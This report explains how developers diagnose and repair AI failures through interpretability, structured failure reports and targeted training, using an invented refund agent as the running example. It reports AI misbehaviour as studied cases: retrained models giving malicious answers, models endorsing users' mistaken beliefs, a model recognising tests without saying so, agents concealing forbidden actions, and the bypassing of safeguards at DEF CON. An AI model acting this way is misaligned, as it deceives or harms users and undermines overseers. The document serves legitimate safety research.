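Developers can study prompts, answers and traces and still have two explanations for the same failure. Suppose the invented refund agent keeps asking for an exchange rate without giving a date. It may leave out every field that a tool treats as optional, or it may treat every refund as if it happened today. Both explanations fit the wrong refunds, but the first predicts missing fields in calls to other tools, while the second predicts current prices where the policy requires old ones. Developers with access to the model itself can look for more evidence in the numbers it computes between reading a request and writing an answer.

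Interpretability research studies the numbers inside a model. Researchers can now find parts of a model that they can strengthen or weaken to make a harmful behaviour more or less common. They have had less success using these findings to repair models, and some convincing explanations failed simple tests.

### Activations, latents and steering

A language model passes the tokens of a text through a series of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers, each of which produces 768 numbers per token.

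Many researchers believe that one of these numbers rarely stands for one concept. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that BehaviorBox uses to compare models, to break each list into parts that are easier to name. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each list of activations by adding up a few of them:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here a is the list of activations for one token, b is a constant list, d₁ is the first direction (a list as long as a), and f₁ is the strength of that direction in a. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. Each direction, together with its strength, is called a latent.

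To label a latent, researchers collect the passages where it is most active and check which output words its direction makes more likely. If the passages all mention the current day, the researchers might call it the "today" latent. This label describes when the latent is active, but it doesn't show how the model uses the latent.

Steering tests this. The researchers add a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations and let the model continue from there:

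new a = a + s × d

A positive s strengthens the latent and a negative s weakens it. Suppose the refund agent runs on an open model, whose internal numbers anyone can read. If weakening the "today" latent makes the agent include the purchase date more often, and weakening randomly chosen latents does not, the latent probably influences the error. The developers also have to read the answers, because a large s turns the output into nonsense, which also removes the original mistake.

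### Comparing a model before and after training

Steering with every latent would take too long, so researchers need a way to choose candidates. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) chose them by comparing two versions of a model. They studied a failure in which a chatbot trained on bad answers in one narrow field starts giving malicious answers in others. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

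The researchers put 44 questions to GPT-4o before and after such training and recorded the activity of 2.1 million latents. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original model with each one, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and selected the ten latents that controlled the malicious behaviour most strongly.

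The most effective latent, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers when they strengthened it. Weakening it suppressed such answers in the retrained models. This helps explain why training on bad car advice could lead a model to suggest robbing a bank. The training seems to have strengthened a general tendency to write like a malicious character, which affected answers on any subject.

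The ranking covered only latents whose activity had risen. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on those whose activity had fallen. The latent whose activity fell the most is especially active at the start of the assistant's answers, and its direction seems to represent ChatGPT's usual explanatory tone. Restoring this latent brought the misalignment score of every retrained model below 1% without making the answers incoherent. So developers could suppress the same failure by weakening one latent or strengthening another, and neither result alone identifies the cause.

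Ranking by activation has two drawbacks. A latent can become more active without causing the failure, as a latent for medical vocabulary might after training on bad health advice. The method also needs a closely related model that does not show the failure, and developers often don't have one.

### Latent attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), two of the same researchers, removed both requirements for choosing candidates in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They give a single model the same prompt several times and compare its responses, called completions, by pairing one that shows the failure with one that does not. They then estimate how much each latent contributed to each completion.

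The exact way to measure a contribution is to set the latent to its average value, run the model again, and see how much less likely the completion becomes. With 2 million latents and 35 pairs of completions, that would take at least 140 million runs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimate the result from a slope instead:

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

As before, a is the list of activations for one token of the prompt, this time at a middle layer, and d is the latent's direction. The list ā is the average of a over many varied prompts, and each dot again stands for a sum of products. The second bracket measures how far the latent is above its usual level.

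The first bracket depends on the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the completion, so a lower loss means a more likely completion. The gradient g contains the rate at which the loss changes with each number in a, so g · d is the slope of the loss in the latent's direction. Returning the latent to its average changes its level by −(a − ā) · d, and multiplying this by the slope gives δ, the approximate change in the loss. If δ is positive, the completion would become less likely without the latent's extra activity.

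The table gives invented values for one latent and one pair of completions.

| Quantity (invented values) | Malicious completion | Harmless completion |
|---|---|---|
| Latent's level above average, (a − ā) · d | 4 | 4 |
| Slope of the loss, g · d | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Estimated contribution, δ | 0.8 | −0.4 |

Returning this latent to its average would multiply the malicious completion's probability by about 0.45 (e^−0.8) and the harmless completion's by about 1.5 (e^0.4). The difference between the two contributions is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2.

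Both completions share a prompt, and the activations on a prompt do not depend on the text that follows, so the first row is the same for both. A latent that responds only to the prompt's subject therefore has a difference near zero, however active it is. The method also ignores latents that become active only after the answer has begun.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the differences over all tokens of the prompt and all pairs, then keep the 100 latents with the largest values. They steer with each of these to check whether it changes the behaviour. This check matters because δ is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant between the latent's current level and its average. If a latent is so strong that reducing it slightly makes no difference to the answer, the slope and δ are both close to zero, even though removing the latent altogether might change the answer. Measuring the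 slope at several levels would give a better estimate but requires more computation.

### Two failures and one latent

The researchers tried the method on two failures. They collected 35 pairs for the first, the malicious behaviour of a model trained to give inaccurate health information. They collected 148 pairs for the second, which they call undesirable validation, where a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

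For each failure, they weakened the selected latents in the misaligned model, strengthened them in a well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. They did the same with the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the two models. In both cases, attribution selected more latents that changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. They needed the well-behaved model only for these comparisons, so developers with only one model can still use attribution and test the results by weakening latents.

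The same latent came first in both cases. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative" because its direction favours words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", and the passages where it is strongest are mostly heated political arguments. Strengthening it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent on either list. The first figure must mean percentage points, since the well-behaved model had shown no misalignment beforehand. The second probably does too.

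If one latent is behind two failures, a single repair might reduce both. But the latent may also make almost any answer more extreme. GPT-5 described the steered answers as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary", and a model that inflames a user's grievance may be failing in a different way from one that politely agrees with a mistaken belief. Developers could compare some steered answers with the original failures to see whether they contain the same mistake.

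### The latent for cryptographic keys

A latent can also look like a cause but have no effect. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The model got 239 right (79.7%) and 61 wrong. They then compared the activity of 24,576 latents on the failures and the successes.

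The latent with the largest difference had the label "cryptographic keys" and was about 56 times as active on the failures. In 45 of the sentences, one person gave the other "the keys". The model got 42 of these wrong (93.3%), compared with 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). This suggested that the word "keys" brings up the concept of encryption, which then interferes with the model's choice of name. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered this explanation and then tested it in three ways.

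| Test | Result that would favour the latent | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the latent on the 45 sentences about keys | Accuracy rises | It fell from 6.7% to 4.4% |
| Predict failures from latents and from raw activations | Latents predict better | 0.927 for the top 100 latents, 0.929 for raw activations |
| Repeat the analysis on five random sets of sentences | The same latent ranks first | It ranked first in one of the five |

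The prediction score is how often a predictor ranks a random failure above a random success, so guessing would score 0.5. Breaking the activations into latents made them easier to name but did not help predict failures. Removing the latent made practically no difference, as accuracy fell by only one sentence. The researchers note that the cause could still lie in an earlier layer or in several latents together.

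The behavioural finding held up much better. In all five sets, the model failed on between 75.0% and 93.3% of the sentences about keys. The latent was active on 42 failures and three successes, which matches the 45 sentences about keys, so it did little more than detect the word. The simple rule "IF the object is 'the keys' THEN expect a failure" has a precision of 93% and a coverage of 69%. Developers could find this rule by counting failures for each object. Still, the latent helped the researchers notice the pattern, because they had expected the eight objects in their sentences to be interchangeable.

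Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked latents by activation, the method that latent attribution improves on. With attribution, they could have treated the right and wrong names as two completions of the same sentence. A latent that detected the word "keys" would then have scored low unless it also made the wrong name more likely.

Even accurate labels are an unreliable guide to a latent's effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents with nearly identical descriptions, both active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Weakening one changed the answer from green to red, while weakening the other had no effect. The second latent instead affected the numerical codes that web pages use for colours. When the model was asked for the code for green, weakening this latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

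In a small follow-up test, a language model ranked the latents in each of ten groups of three to five similar latents, to guess which one would change an answer. A score of 0 means the right latent always ranked first, and 1 means it always ranked last. Given only the passages in which each latent was most active, the model scored 0.457, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding the words each latent makes more likely and the later latents it connects to improved the score to 0.355. Anthropic presents the results as preliminary, but they are a good reason to test a latent by steering with it before trusting its label.

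### Why explanations seldom lead to repairs

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations of this kind often cannot be used to repair a model. A mechanic can replace a faulty part because it has a known function and behaves the same way every time. But changing a latent often affects several behaviours at once, as strengthening the "provocative" latent did. The same change may also work on one prompt and fail on a similar one. Several latents may control the same behaviour, and there is no principled way to decide which one is the cause.

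The results may not carry over to new kinds of text either. Lee and colleagues cite a latent for refusing requests, which researchers found in chat conversations but which did not hold up on ordinary web text. They also rate four families of interpretability methods by whether the methods' claims can be proved wrong, hold up when repeated and predict new behaviour. None meets all three standards, and sparse autoencoders do worst on repeatability.

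*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that a method may return an explanation even when there is nothing to explain. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, without a correction for the number of tests, linked parts of the salmon's brain to the emotions in the photographs. Similarly, researchers have found latents that seem meaningful in neural networks with random weights, which have not learned anything.

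Correcting for the number of tests removes only the simplest false findings. A network may contain several mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour. If researchers disable one, another may take over, so a latent can contribute to a failure even though removing it changes nothing. This is one reason the GPT-2 experiment does not completely rule out the "cryptographic keys" latent as a cause. Steering can also mislead, because it may show that a latent can produce a failure when a different mechanism produced it in the original case.

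The persona research partly supports the sceptics. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to realign a model, and in one case 200 removed the malicious behaviour completely. Developers could have tried this without knowing about any latent. But the "toxic persona" latent sometimes revealed that a training procedure would make a model malicious before the model's sampled answers did.

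### Replies to the objection

Some repairs based on a model's internals have worked. Lee and colleagues mention Sieve, a project that improved a model's code by steering with latents for regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. They also describe models that judge X-rays of arthritic knees using concepts that doctors defined. When doctors corrected the models' judgments about these concepts, the final results improved significantly. But experts have to choose the concepts, and the same concepts may not suit another task.

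*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stricter statistics rather than giving up on interpretability. It proposes that researchers treat an explanation as an estimate, report how uncertain it is, and check whether other explanations fit the evidence equally well. If others do, researchers should report them all. A simpler safeguard, which the paper considers only a minimum, is to repeat the analysis on a version of the model or data for which the explanation cannot be true. Developers could apply this to latent attribution by randomly swapping the labels "failure" and "success" within the pairs and ranking the latents again. If the largest differences are as big as before, the original ranking means little. Twenty such repetitions are enough to reach the usual 5% significance threshold, and the model doesn't need retraining. Dupre la Tour and Mossing already do a related check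 by comparing their steering results with the effects of random latents.

Another response is to judge an explanation by its usefulness. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), shifting from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on specific safety problems where it can measure progress. This avoids arguing over which mechanism is the true one. But a practical benchmark still needs a comparison with random or simpler methods, because without one a useless explanation may appear to help.

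Researchers at Goodfire think part of the trouble comes from sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that individual neurons in language models are active on few inputs, and that short descriptions can predict when they activate. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers can study networks without first training a second network to untangle them. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds, explanations would no longer depend on how the autoencoder was trained, but researchers would still need to test the effect of a neuron that has a clear description.

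### Descriptions that can replace a component

A program makes such a test possible because it can replace the component it describes. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) use programs to describe attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the others. They recorded each head's attention patterns on simple stories, had Claude Sonnet 4 write Python functions that reproduced them, and kept the functions that worked best on new text.

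They then replaced a quarter of the heads in three language models with these programs. In the best case, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 16%. Writing 1,664 programs for four models cost about $150. The perplexity result is less impressive because the researchers began with the heads that were easiest to imitate. In TinyLlama, one of the three models, switching off that quarter of the heads did about as well as replacing them.

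These programs describe how heads normally work, and Hayes and colleagues did not use them to explain a failure. A developer could try this by replacing a suspect head with its program and checking whether the failure changes. If the program reproduces both the normal behaviour and the failure, the developer can look for the mistake in the code.

### Translating activations into text

Anthropic has turned to a more direct way of making activations readable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first copy writes a description of a list of activations, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain much of the information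 in the activations.

For the refund agent, a description of the activations just before the tool call might mention that the refund is happening today. This would be easier to read than a list of latents, and the developers would not have to guess in advance which concepts mattered. But training rewards a description for helping the second copy recover the activations, whether or not the description is true. In experiments, the descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training.

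They used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised it was being tested, although its answers did not mention this. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompts. Developers who use these descriptions to find causes should also check them with other methods, because a fluent sentence is at least as easy to believe as the label "cryptographic keys".

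*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. The team used to aim mainly at fully understanding neural networks, and now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to understand cases of misaligned behaviour, catch them during training and deployment, and predict how future training will affect a model's alignment.

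The change is happening partly because developers may learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly. Recent incidents, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to conceal forbidden actions, have also increased demand for root-cause investigations. A trace shows what an agent did, but investigators often need to know what the agent had inferred about its situation.

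### When to look inside

Looking inside a model is worthwhile when two explanations fit its behaviour equally well and the choice between them affects the repair. The refund developers should first try tests that could separate their two explanations. The first explanation gains support if the agent also leaves optional fields out of requests unrelated to dates, and the second does if the agent fills in those fields but uses current prices for old purchases. The developers need to study the agent's activations only if such tests leave the question open.

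The other good reason is that a repair has to work in cases nobody has tested. The model trained on bad car advice could give malicious answers to almost any question, so correcting its answers to the 44 test questions would not show that its other answers were safe. Developers could check whether the repair also makes the "toxic persona" latent less active on new prompts. High activity would be a reason to keep testing, though the model could still be unsafe without it, since another mechanism might produce the same behaviour.

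The amount of work depends mostly on whether suitable tools already exist for the model. The main GPT-2 analysis took about twenty minutes on a laptop because the researchers could download a trained sparse autoencoder. Other researchers have published autoencoders for larger open models, such as Google's Gemma 2. For a new model, developers may have to train one themselves, and customers who can only send prompts to a company's model cannot see its activations. The invented shop can probably skip this work by making the exchange-rate tool require the date of purchase, since that repair should work whichever explanation is right.

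## What makes a failure actionable for developers

A failure is actionable when it is specific and well enough supported that someone can choose a fix and check that it worked. The invented shop's developers had more than a description of their failure. They could reproduce the error, knew of similar requests that the agent handled correctly, and had traced the wrong amount to one tool call. This evidence let them choose a repair, an exchange-rate tool that requires the date of purchase. The evidence needed depends on what the developer has to do next.

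| What the developer has to do | Evidence needed | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | The exact input, the versions of the model and tools, and the number of failures in repeated attempts | A chance error looks like a pattern, or an update hides the failure before anyone has studied it |
| Find where it stops | Similar cases that the model gets right | The repair is too narrow, or it breaks behaviour that was correct |
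| Choose the part to change | A trace, and reruns with one part changed | Developers rewrite the instructions when the fault lies in a tool |
| Judge how much it matters | Frequency in real use, failure rate and the cost of one failure | Developers start with the largest group of test failures, which may be harmless |
| Recognise success | New related cases, and ordinary cases to reveal side effects | A patch passes because it fits the old cases |

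### What reviewers accept as a flaw

Failure reports often include too little evidence that the failure will happen again. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes a two-day event at the hacking conference DEF CON, where 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. A panel that included people responsible for OLMo's safety judged whether each flaw was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted OLMo's documentation.

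The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review because the flaw seemed insignificant. Most often, the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure instead of a systematic problem. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), a commentary on the event from a Georgetown University research centre, explains that participants had to prove their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. This means running each prompt several times, because a language model's answers to the same prompt vary.

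Single examples can still be a useful start. One participant, a security engineer, first submitted individual prompts that got past OLMo's safeguards and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. The panel then offered $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. After several conversations with the panel, the engineer produced systematic demonstrations and earned $2,350 in total. But the $50 payments also attracted many similar prompts, and the panel stopped offering them for this kind of attack after the first day.

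The event's software recorded every prompt and output, so participants could not submit only the model's failures. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match the data. McGregor and colleagues most wanted a way for participants to label each output by hand, for example as safe or unsafe. Reviewers could then recalculate the failure rate and check the doubtful cases.

A large number of failures is not enough to make a report actionable either. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some messages. A report of one missed email has little use, and even thousands may lead only to a routine update of the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter. Cattell and colleagues also warn that companies often update their models without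 showing users the version number, so developers may no longer be able to reproduce a reported failure. A report should therefore record the date and, if possible, the version.

In *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 red-teamers, who attack AI systems to find weaknesses. The interviewees agreed that a report needs the threat model (who might cause the harm, and how), details of the method, the harms that occurred during testing, and information someone can use to reduce those harms. Because the interviewees look for failures, the interviews are weaker evidence about what helps the people who fix them.

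### Finding the part to change

Someone outside the company can rarely tell which part of a system is at fault. Most of the DEF CON reports concerned harmful requests that OLMo should have refused. A second model, WildGuard, was supposed to catch these. While processing the reports, the panel discovered that when WildGuard flagged a problem, the event's software sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. This made the safeguards easier to bypass. Participants could not see this setting, so a developer who had only their reports might have retrained one of the models when changing the software would have helped.

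A failure may even call for a change to the documentation. OLMo's documentation implied that it supported all common uses, but another participant showed that it readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel responded by adding to the documentation that OLMo is not meant for legal advice. This warns careful users but doesn't change OLMo's answers.

For the refund agent, the wrong exchange rate could come from any of five parts, and different evidence would point to each.

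| Part | Evidence that points to it | Invented refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Adding one sentence prevents the error in repeated runs | The instructions never mention the date of purchase |
| Tool | The tool accepts an incomplete request or returns a wrong result | The exchange-rate tool treats the date as optional |
| Environment | Other agents fail in the same way because something is missing | The order database does not store the date |
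| Training data | The error survives changes to the instructions, and the training examples contain it | Old examples use today's exchange rate |
| Reward | Wrong answers score higher than right ones on the same task | Training rewarded short tool calls |

When two of these are true at once, the best repair is often the one developers can test most easily, even if another part contributed to the error.

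### Ranking failures by harm

Developers usually have more failures than time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that organisations don't need to address every risk that testers find, but recommends a clear process for turning findings into improvements. The size of a group is a poor basis for choosing, since it depends on where the search looked. A better measure is the harm a failure does in real use:

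expected harm = number of conversations × share that meet the condition × failure rate × average cost of one failure

Suppose 5% of the shop agent's conversations with customers involve refunds, and 0.2% involve foreign-currency refunds. The agent gets 55% of the foreign-currency refunds wrong. It also forgets to send a confirmation after 6% of all refunds and, very rarely, pays a refund to another customer's card. The table gives invented figures for 100,000 conversations.

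| Failure (invented) | Cases in the tests | Share of conversations | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 | Average cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong foreign-currency refund | 60 | 0.2% | 55% | 110 | $12 | $1,320 |
| No confirmation | 15 | 5% | 6% | 300 | $2 | $600 |
| Refund to another customer's card | 1 | 5% | 0.04% | 2 | $1,500 | $3,000 |

The currency error forms the largest group of failures, but the missing confirmation is the most frequent in real use, with 300 failures against 110 for the currency error. Once the developers include the cost of each failure, the one that appeared only once in the tests becomes the most urgent.

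The developers can compare two failures without knowing exactly how much harm each one does. The currency error does more harm overall than the missing confirmation if one wrong refund is more than 300/110, or about 2.7, times as harmful as one missing message. The currency error's 55% failure rate was measured on only 40 requests and could be as low as 40%, which would raise that threshold to 3.75. The assumed ratio is 6, so the currency error would still do more harm. The estimate for the wrong card is much less certain, because a failure this rare may appear once or not at all in a test. The developers should search the payment records for more cases before relying on it.

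An average can also hide harm that no improvement elsewhere makes up for. Cattell and colleagues describe a range from errors that matter only in large numbers to incidents a developer cannot accept even once. Failures of the second kind belong at the top of the list regardless of the formula's result. Identifying them takes judgment. On the DEF CON panel, whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on the user's purpose or local law, and the reviewers had to consult experts on some reports.

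### Training on the failures themselves

Some repairs do not require anyone to read a description of the failure. Huang and colleagues trained two models on questions that ProbeLLM had found. They mixed questions each model had answered wrongly with ones it had answered correctly, so that it would not forget what it could already do. They used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model gave eight answers to each question and received a reward of 1 for each answer that GPT-5.2 marked correct.

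Both models improved on a separate set of difficult questions from ProbeLLM's search. The gains grew until the training set reached about 150 to 200 examples, then levelled off, and scores dropped slightly with more. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger sets contained too many similar failures, which pulled the model towards narrow patterns. Performance on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same throughout.

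The result is encouraging, but the test favours the method. Most of the difficult questions were ones the original model had got wrong, and a model that retries such questions will get some right by luck. Huang and colleagues also don't report a comparison with training on the same number of randomly chosen questions, so it is unclear how much the choice of failures mattered.

The training used the raw questions and answers, without the descriptions. Grouping might still have helped with the drop at larger sizes, because a developer could have limited the number of examples from each group without needing descriptions of the groups.

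### Generating new cases from a description

A failure description could be more useful for producing cases that the search did not find. In Forge, which Yuan and Qian (2026) present in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, a language model reads the traces of failed runs and rewrites the instructions. Another model sorts the same failures into a memory of failure modes, each with a description and the runs that support it. When the validation score stops improving, Forge generates new training tasks from the recent failure modes, with more tasks for modes with more failures.

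One failure mode is "incomplete paginated search". On a music service, an agent had to follow every classical artist with at least 16 followers, but it missed one because it read only the first page of results. On a payment service, it accepted only two of ten requests for the same reason. The description doesn't mention music or payments, so Forge can use it to write tasks for other apps.

Forge writes four kinds of task for each failure mode. Some require the same correction in a new setting, some look similar but require different behaviour, some change the one condition that determines which behaviour is right, and some add distractions. A second model rejects tasks that are invalid or miss the intended failure. On four benchmarks, it accepted 234 of 270 attempts.

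Yuan and Qian tested Forge on eight benchmarks with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model whose weights stayed fixed. They added one component at a time.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 55.66 |
| With instructions revised after failures | 64.17 |
| Also with new tasks based on random training tasks | 62.38 |
| With failure memory to guide the new tasks | 68.24 |
| With all four kinds of task | 72.18 |

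The best competing system scored 67.26. About half of Forge's total gain came from revising the instructions, which requires only the raw traces. New tasks helped only when failures guided them. Random tasks lowered the score, but that drop could be chance, since most of the benchmarks appear to have only about 100 test tasks.

The experiment does not show whether the descriptions mattered. Forge's generator writes a task from a description and a complete failed run, and no version received the run alone. Yuan and Qian argue, plausibly, that a model working from a single failure tends to produce near-copies of it, but they did not test this here.

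The new tasks were also useful outside Forge. When Yuan and Qian added them to the data for ordinary reinforcement learning and kept the number of training steps the same, test scores rose from 57% to 65% on questions that require several documents, from 69% to 73% on financial labels and from 43% to 51% on legal judgments. The baseline was trained only on the original data, so some of the gain may come from having more varied tasks of any kind.

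Forge can also act on a failure that isn't real. One question was which actor played Marty McFly in *Back to the Future* and co-hosted a certain awards ceremony. The program answered "Michael J. Fox", but the reference answer was "Michael Andrew Fox". Forge recorded this as a failure to give the name in the required form and generated four tasks about names. Most people would accept the original answer, so it would be better to fix the checker. Part of Forge's gain may come from learning what the benchmarks' checkers accept, which would not help a user.

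### Collecting data and warning robots

The clearest evidence that failure groups can guide a repair comes from robotics. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) used one language model to explain each collision of a robot in a simulated office and a second to group the explanations. The groups included thin protruding objects, featureless walls and misjudged gaps.

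The researchers then collected 40,000 training samples from parts of the office with such features. The failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. With the same number of samples from all over the office, it fell only to 34%. This comparison, which the ProbeLLM experiment lacks, shows that the choice of data mattered. The researchers could also have collected samples around the recorded collisions without naming any group, but they did not try this. A description has a clearer advantage in a new building, where people can use it to find glass doors and bare walls before the robot has hit one.

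Gupta and colleagues also gave the failure modes to a model that watches the robot's camera feed and warns of collisions. They tested a similar monitor on videos of car crashes. The table gives F1 scores in percent. The trained classifiers learned from labelled examples and received no descriptions.

| Monitor | Crashes, same video collection | Crashes, different collection | Robot, same building | Robot, different building |
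|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 65.3 | 25.2 | 78.8 | 22.4 |
| General model, no failure modes | 54.1 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 40.5 |
| General model with failure modes | 71.4 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 50.0 |

Adding the failure modes raised every score by 8 to 17 points. It also gave earlier warnings, which for the robot came 1.21 seconds before a collision instead of 0.76. This is the only experiment in the four studies that removes the descriptions and keeps everything else the same, so it is the best evidence that they can help.

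The experiment does not show whether raw failures would work as well as descriptions. In the familiar building, the classifier trained on examples did slightly better than the monitor given descriptions. In the new building it did 28 points worse, but 18 of those points remain when the monitor's general model is given no failure modes, so most of the gap comes from using a different model. A fairer test would show the general model a few recordings of collisions instead of the descriptions. Gupta and colleagues present both uses as proofs of concept.

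### Recommendations for people to carry out

When people choose the repair, they need output they can read. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) introduces 15 tools that check an agent's instructions, inputs and outputs. Some apply fixed rules, such as checking that Python code is valid, but most ask a language model for a verdict, an explanation and three suggested corrections. Further tools look for a root cause and rate each failure as minor, moderate or critical.

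Mulian and colleagues ran the tools on CUGA, an IBM system of cooperating agents, as it attempted 24 tasks with each of three models. The tools raised alarms at rates of 64% to 88%, and many of the problems did not stop the agents from succeeding. A developer could not have acted on the raw list of problems, so the researchers gave the results to GPT-4o, which ranked the agents by the severity of their errors and suggested where to begin.

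Explanations of failures were more useful when they also drew on a successful run of the same task. The researchers took 26 pairs of runs in which one model had solved a task and another had failed it. They compared explanations based on the failed run alone with explanations based on both runs. Using both runs gave a better explanation in 12 pairs and an about equal one in the other 14. In one task, an agent had to work out how many days of a subscription remained. The tool reported only that the last agent had not given a valid answer when it used the failed run alone, but with both runs it found that an earlier agent had rounded the number incorrectly. The researchers themselves judged the explanations, but the result is consistent with the argument for including contrast cases in descriptions.

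The team then changed CUGA's instructions, such as by correcting examples that contradicted the rules and using the same variable names throughout. They tested the changes on 204 tasks from a different benchmark. The share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts rose from 47% to 52% with GPT-4o, from 38% to 46% with Llama 4 Maverick and from 35% to 42% with Mistral Medium. In a task-by-task comparison for the three models, 30 tasks were newly solved and 7 that had worked before failed.

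Testing on a different benchmark is a strength because the changes could not simply fit the original failures. But the study has no control in which someone improves the same instructions without seeing the diagnosis, and removing contradictions from a prompt might help regardless of what the tools found. The study also doesn't compare the tools with engineers reading the raw traces, although one log was 200 megabytes long and the tool's explanation saved considerable time in finding the fault.

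### Patches that hide the symptom

A repair can remove every known failure and leave the cause in place. For example, OpenAI's instruction to suppress goblins in Codex changed the model's output without changing the learned habit. Such a patch can be sensible while developers work on a better fix, but they need to know that the cause remains. They also can't tell whether the cause is fixed from a successful correction to one run, like those CausalFlow finds, because the correction may not work for other requests.

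Suppose most of the refund agent's currency failures involved euros. A developer adds the instruction "For euros, use the exchange rate from the day of purchase", and a colleague changes the tool to reject requests without a date. They test both repairs on three sets of 20 requests.

| Requests (invented) | Wrong before | Wrong with the new instruction | Wrong with the new tool |
|---|---|---|---|
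| Euro refunds that failed in the first tests | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| New refunds in yen and pounds | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Questions about what a coat costs today in euros | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The two repairs look equally good on the old failures. The yen and pound refunds show that the instruction is too narrow, and the price questions show that it is also too broad, because a customer who has not bought the coat yet has no purchase date.

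The developers should set such cases aside before the repair begins, and whoever writes the repair should not see them. Sibling tasks work well for the second row because they keep the trigger and change the rest. The third row needs cases in which the old behaviour was right. It also helps to look for the same mistake where it has a different effect. For example, if the shop only blocks payments that don't match the policy, wrong refunds will stop, but the agent will still quote the wrong amount to customers who ask what they will get back.

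### A failure report for the refund agent

The invented report below gives the shop's developers what they need to make the repair. It separates the mistake being repaired from others that affect the same requests. Of the 22 new foreign-currency refunds that failed, 19 used today's exchange rate and 3 were not converted. The proposed repair should prevent the 19 but not the other 3, so the developers should not expect the failure rate to fall to zero.

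| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Failure | The agent converts a foreign price at today's exchange rate. The shop's policy requires the rate from the day of purchase. |
| Example | A customer bought a coat for €120 on 3 March and returned it on 24 March. The correct refund was $130.80, and the agent paid $126.00. |
| How to reproduce it | Run test 417 with version 12 of the instructions and version 2.3 of the exchange-rate tool. The model version and full trace are attached. The error occurred in 8 of 10 runs. |
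| Failure rate | 19 of 40 new foreign-currency refunds, drawn at random from the shop's records (95% range 33% to 63%) |
| Where it stops | No errors in 10 runs with the same coat bought in dollars, or in 10 runs with a euro purchase returned on the same day |
| Separate failures | Refunds with no currency conversion; refunds at today's sale price |
| Cause | The agent asks for an exchange rate without giving a date, and the tool returns today's rate. With the date added at that step, 10 of 10 reruns succeeded. Without it, 2 of 10 did. |
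| Still unknown | Why the agent leaves out the date |
| Harm | About 95 wrong refunds per 100,000 conversations, at an average cost of $12 each, or $1,140 in total |
| Until the repair is ready | Staff handle all foreign-currency refunds |
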